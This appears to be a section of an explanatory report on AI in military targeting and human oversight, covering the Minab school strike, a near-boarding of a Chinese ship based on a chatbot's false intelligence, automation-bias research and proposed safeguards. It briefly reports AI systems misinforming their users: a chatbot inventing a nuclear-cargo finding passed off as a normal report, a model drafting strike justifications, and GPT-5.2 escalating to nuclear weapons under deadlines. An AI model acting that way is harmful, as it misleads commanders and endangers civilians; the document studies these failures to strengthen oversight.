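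About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists seven that formally proposed negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Ukraine, although at war, was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). China suggested in a 2022 paper that states should ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Under its narrow definition, a weapon would qualify only if it were impossible to stop once launched.

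The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit the rest. Its concern about unpredictability relates to Article 57, because a commander who doesn't know what a weapon will strike, or when, can hardly verify the target.

The conference ran from 16 to 20 November and ended after 4 a.m. the next day. Some formal sessions had already been cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report. The delegates gave the expert group two more years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This is a small advance, since the group now has a mandate to produce a text. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties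 can block that text in 2028.

Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did to get past the same kind of deadlock when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but the bans still changed what many other armies buy. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, though some may not want it to be binding.

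A treaty of either kind might not have covered the strike on the clinic, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and the colonel did intervene, though for only four minutes. In 2023 the United States promoted a broader but legally non-binding political declaration on military AI, which covers decision-support systems and calls for a responsible human chain of command.

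## How can a commander keep real authority with only minutes to decide?

In the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. An officer reviewing 1,000 targets in a day without a break would have 86 seconds for each. That is long enough to approve a strike but rarely long enough to find out whether the building on the screen is still a barracks. At this pace, a commander keeps real authority mainly by deciding in advance what the staff may do without asking, which acts must wait for a second source, and who can stop them. These precautions take time or limit freedom of action, and some engagements leave too little time for any delay.

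### How long does each target get?

No military relies on one officer, so suppose that 20 teams (an invented number) review targets in parallel around the clock. At 1,000 targets a day, each target gets about 29 minutes of one team's attention. Kane and Chaudhry give two other rates, from separate sources. Pentagon data show 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 342 a day, and the book *Project Maven* credits the military's targeting software with a pace of 5,000 targets in a day.

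| Targets per day | One continuous reviewer | 20 teams in parallel |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 342 | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 84 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | Under 6 minutes |

In the table, every review starts and ends on the day of the strike, but planners can check a fixed building long before a war. If the same 20 teams had also spent the five days before the attack reviewing those 1,000 targets, each target would have had nearly three hours of review. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which is a serious military reason. Still, the hurry came largely from the American plan, and a different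 plan could have allowed more time.

A staff can also spend more time on some targets than on others. Twenty teams have 28,800 minutes of work in a day. If they spend two hours on each of the 100 targets closest to homes, schools and clinics, they still have almost 19 minutes for each of the other 900. If there were 5,000 targets a day and the same share were sensitive, two hours on each of those 500 would take 60,000 minutes, more than twice what the teams have. The commander would then have to strike fewer targets, find more reviewers or accept a poorer check.

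### What AI did in the Iran campaign

US Central Command ran much of its targeting through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

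On the first day, 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American intelligence database still listed it that way. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017. Images from a year later show a football pitch and brightly painted walls. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database.

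Other accounts of the failure are harder to reconcile. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery in which the school did not appear. An image from 2019 ought to have shown the pitch, so either the picture was poor or one of the accounts is wrong. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, CNN had earlier reported that commanders disregarded a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. If so, somebody noticed the danger in time, and the failure was partly one of not acting on the warning.

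The evidence about AI's role comes mostly from unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry. They told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Nobody has explained why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

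It is not publicly known whether software or a person first proposed the school as a target. Bloomberg reported that the site went into Maven with other candidates and emerged among the targets recommended for the first day. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises this as a recommendation by Maven, which goes slightly further than Bloomberg's wording. On 23 October, with the inquiry still unpublished, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, but he did not claim to have seen proof.

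In March, former officials blamed humans rather than AI for the strike, because people had fed stale data into Maven. The old database entry could have misled a staff working without AI, but Maven may have made the mistake harder to catch. An officer who takes hours to compile a target list has more chances to look at a recent picture than one who receives the list in minutes, and less reason to assume that software has already checked one. Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much this mattered at Minab until it publishes its report.

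Another check was missing for reasons unrelated to software. The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, launched in 2022, called for real-time mapping of civilians near a target. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. For this one strike, Bloomberg's reporters say it is unclear whether a review would have raised the alarm. Even the old team could not have reviewed 1,000 targets in a day, since ten people working 12 hours each would have had about seven minutes per target, but it could have looked at the school in January.

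A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding is not binding, but it is based on the duty to verify a target, and verification is the step a rushed staff is most likely to shorten.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Experiments suggest that a person who approves a machine's advice is an unreliable safeguard, even with time to think. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer that reported problems. When the computer missed a problem, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the computer recommended a wrong action,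 the students using it followed the advice about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were always right.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a study of how over-reliance on AI varies between people. Participants identified aircraft, saw advice supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore leave officers more trusting of AI without making them better at checking its advice.

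The participants in that study were members of the public, and the advice they received did not come from a language model. A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested trained professionals with a language model. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of instruction in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower on average.

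Those doctors averaged twelve and a half minutes per case, far more than a single reviewer would have had on the first day in Iran, but less than each of the 20 imaginary teams. The sample was small, and the doctors were in no danger as they read the case descriptions. Soldiers under fire might check less, but they might also be more suspicious than the doctors because they know somebody is trying to deceive them.

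More oversight does not always produce better decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both where people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI where the AI alone was better. A commander should therefore put human checks where people know something the software doesn't, for example that a compound now contains a school. Asking an officer to recheck the software's distance calculations would mostly use up minutes.

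### The Chinese ship

An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how an AI error can spread through a staff even when people have hours to find it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

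The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* recounts the incident as CNN's sources described it. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with public information and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into an intelligence report, which went out. Aircraft were already airborne and armed troops were preparing to board when officials looked closer, discovered AI's part in the report and halted the operation.

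The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen looks like a guess that needs checking, but in the standard report format it looks like the work of an intelligence service. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the report was formatted like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate. Even commanders who distrusted AI could have done so, because they had no indication that they were relying on it.

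All of this rests on unnamed sources. Four told CNN that the military had moved towards an interception, and two described the boarding party and the aircraft, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not answer CNN's questions, and Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

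A Defense Department official told The Daily Beast, in *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department was committed to rigorous verification, but declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operations. The statement neither confirms nor denies the story. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general to investigate both the ship case and Minab. But their letter relied on public reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* quotes Chinese analysts but no Chinese official.

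One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive considers it merely a misuse of resources, since somebody caught the error in time. Boarding a Chinese ship would probably have caused a serious diplomatic crisis, but that is still short of a war. It is encouraging that human review caught the error, even if late. However, sources can describe this case because the error was caught, while an error that nobody caught would have been filed as good intelligence.

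In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until the two governments agreed on an inspection in a Saudi port, where inspectors found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but nobody had boarded the ship by force. The accusation was as wrong as the chatbot's false intelligence about a Chinese cargo, but the slower procedure in 1993 made the mistake much less dangerous.

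### Limits and defaults set in advance

Some decisions must be made too quickly for any review. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears over the horizon 30 kilometres from the island's escort ship reaches it in 100 seconds. The island's government can make most of that decision weeks earlier. It might allow the ship's automated defences to fire at any missile approaching the convoy unless the captain stops them, require the captain's approval to fire at an aircraft, and reserve any strike on the enemy's mainland for ministers. The captain then has little control over each shot at a missile, but the government has already decided, with time for debate, what the defences may shoot at.

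Such limits reflect their writers' assumptions, which may not fit the war. If airlines move a route closer to the convoy, an old rule about aircraft could become deadly. An enemy who works out the limits can also stay just outside them, for example by shadowing the tankers with aircraft that never quite qualify as a threat. The government could let each authorisation lapse after 48 hours unless renewed, which forces a review but creates a new danger if communications fail on the second day.

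Staffs also need a rule for what happens when nobody can confirm a report in time. A simple calculation shows why that rule should differ between acts. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *F* the harm of acting on a false report, and *H* the harm of holding back when the report is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and holding back a cost of *pH*, so acting is better only if:

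*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

Suppose that boarding an innocent Chinese ship by force would be nine times as harmful as letting a real nuclear cargo pass. The staff should then board only if it is more than 90% sure the cargo is nuclear. Firing an interceptor at a false radar contact over empty sea wastes a missile, whereas ignoring a real attack may sink a tanker. If ignoring a real attack is 99 times as bad, the staff should fire at any contact that is more than 1% likely to be one. It could then be right to fire at a contact with a 2% chance of being an attack, even though it should not board a ship with an 80% chance of carrying nuclear cargo.

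Under a default of delay, an act on the first list, such as a boarding, does not go ahead until somebody has confirmed the reason for it. If the ship is 12 hours from port, spending two hours checking its manifest does almost no harm. Waiting does more harm when the opportunity is short, and an enemy who knows the rule can exploit it by jamming communications so that the confirmation never arrives. Officers may also use the rule to avoid awkward decisions, sending every one to a queue. Each default should therefore have a deadline, after which a named person must decide with whatever information there is.

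### Marking claims and confirming them

A label showing where the claim about the cargo came from might have stopped the ship operation before any aircraft took off. The label would have to be attached to that specific claim, because a general note that AI had helped with the report could have meant only that software had corrected the grammar. A useful label might record that the ship's name came from its manifest, that a chatbot had inferred what the cargo was, and that no analyst had checked the inference. For the school at Minab, the label would have needed to include the date of the imagery and the date when anyone had last confirmed the building's use.

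Labels take some time to write and more to read. If AI has been used in nearly every document, readers soon learn nothing from a general warning, so the staff should reserve prominent warnings for claims that would change the decision if they were false. Common rules would also help. CNN's sources described a patchwork of AI systems across the military and intelligence services, with no single standard for checking their output.

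Software can do part of the checking. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The function seems worth having, but it cannot search a database it has no access to, and the analyst's 2019 observations were in such a database. It also gives officers a better reason to assume that Maven has done the checking for them, an assumption that was part of the original problem.

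For acts that could widen a war, a second source should be independent of the first. Suppose a report that a ship carries weapons has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. An independent source, such as a port official who watched the loading, would support the report in 90% of cases where it was right and 10% where it was wrong. If the official agrees, the odds rise ninefold to 36 to 1, or about 97%. Suppose instead the second source is another officer who reads the same finished report, and would agree in 95% of cases where it was right and 90% where it was wrong. That officer's agreement raises the chance only to about 81%.

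Asking a second chatbot may be closer to the second case than to the first, since different models often make the same mistakes. Tian Feng, a Chinese AI researcher whom Global Times quotes on the ship case, recommends the traditional intelligence practice of checking reports against multiple sources. Some true reports will fail this test. In the example, the port official would not confirm one in ten of them, so a commander who insisted on confirmation would let those cargoes through.

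### Someone who can say no

Each consequential decision also needs one named person who can refuse it. A rule that gave the decision from the start to one of the officials who questioned the ship report might have brought them in earlier, which would have saved a good deal of fuel and anxiety. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) offers some experimental support. Participants who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors that come from following a machine. However, they expected to justify themselves in an interview with a psychologist, which is mild pressure compared with what an officer faces in a war.

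A single decision-owner can become a bottleneck. If each decision takes ten minutes, one person can make six an hour, so 1,000 decisions a day would require seven people on duty at all times, or 21 working eight-hour shifts. The staff would also need a list of deputies in case an attack killed the owner or cut the line to headquarters. An owner with no time to check and no real freedom to refuse would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A sensible rule would cap the number of decisions an owner may take in an hour. When the queue exceeds the cap, strikes would wait, and the commander could see that they were arriving faster than the owners could review them.

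A record made at the time lets others check later whether the officer who owned a decision really made it. WarMatrix keeps such records automatically in wargames. In a real headquarters, the software can log what appeared on the screen and when, and the officer can add one line on what he or she checked and one on why the decision could not wait. At a minute each, 1,000 entries a day would take each of 20 teams 50 minutes. The officer has to write those lines personally. If a language model drafts the justification, as Claude reportedly did for the strikes on Iran, the record may contain a well-argued reason that nobody had in mind when approving the strike. In the 100 seconds of a missile attack, there is no time to write anything, so only the automatic log will exist.

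### Planting false advice in a wargame

Armed forces can test these precautions in peacetime. A staff could play a day of the blockade with an AI adviser that makes 40 recommendations, eight of which the organisers have altered. Three could rest on old data, as at Minab, and three on an invented inference formatted as a normal report, as in the ship case. The other two could break a limit the commander has set. Some of the unaltered recommendations should be alarming but correct, so that players can't do well just by refusing anything dramatic.

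Half of the staffs would play with the usual procedures and half with labels, a confirmation rule and a named owner. With invented numbers, a typical staff from each group might do as follows:

| | Usual procedures | New procedures |
|---|---:|---:|
| False advice caught before anyone acted on it | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Good advice rejected | 2 of 32 | 5 of 32 |
| Average time per decision | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
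| Decisions explained correctly the next day | 22 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The new procedures catch three more false recommendations, but they also lose three good ones and take 200 more minutes over the day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the six recommendations were. Sparing three clinics would justify many late convoys, but missing three chances to stop a landing could lose the island. The organisers should play out the consequences of each mistake instead of adding up the errors, and should repeat the game at a faster pace to find the point where the new procedures break down.

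To test whether an officer can explain a decision, an examiner who did not attend the game could read the record the next day and ask the officer which source mattered most and what would have changed the decision. People easily make up good reasons afterwards, so the examiner should compare the answers with what the officer wrote at the time and with the log of documents the officer opened. If the officer cites a satellite picture that nobody opened, the answer should not count as an explanation.

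Players who expect traps will be unusually alert, and a fifth of the advice in this game is false, probably far more than in a headquarters with a decent system. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching cluttered images for objects missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A detection rate from a single day of play is therefore likely to be too high. The organisers could get a more realistic figure by hiding one or two false reports in several weeks of routine training, with a safeguard that stops anyone from acting on them outside the exercise.

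The opposing team should know the procedures too. If it knows that a boarding requires two sources, it may feed the same lie to both. If it knows that the staff delays when in doubt, it may create doubt just before a real attack.

### When waiting is fatal

Two incidents in the Persian Gulf show why many officers distrust a preference for delay. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark*. The crew had been tracking the aircraft but did not recognise the attack in time or fire in defence, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose officers knew what had happened to the *Stark*, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

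Supporters of faster AI-assisted command can cite both incidents. A machine that recognised the attack could have helped the *Stark*. On the *Vincennes*, the ship's system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. People misread good data under stress, and an AI adviser that repeatedly flagged the climb might have saved the airliner. Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that a traditional headquarters staff is too slow to survive a modern war. An enemy who decides in minutes will not wait for a commander to find a second source, and a mobile missile launcher may drive away during legal review.

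The reply is strongest for targets like the school. It was a fixed building, and the Americans would have lost very little by waiting a week to strike it, even if it had still been a naval headquarters. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a cargo ship at 15 knots. Neither the *Stark* nor the mobile launcher justifies hurrying decisions about targets that stay put or move slowly. The deadline games in which GPT-5.2 turned to nuclear weapons are another reason for care, since they suggest that an AI adviser may become more forceful when told that time is running out.

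That answer is weaker for a ship under attack, because delaying by default would leave it open to the kind of strike that hit the *Stark*. A captain can sometimes buy time with steps that are easy to reverse, such as turning away, jamming the missile's radar or sending a warning on a channel that airliners monitor. The *Vincennes* did send warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. If no such step is available, someone has to accept in advance that the defences will either fire on some innocent aircraft or let some missiles through. Better sensors can reduce both risks but not remove them. No approval procedure will help a captain with 100 seconds left, so a government that finds neither risk acceptable would have to keep its ships farther from the danger.
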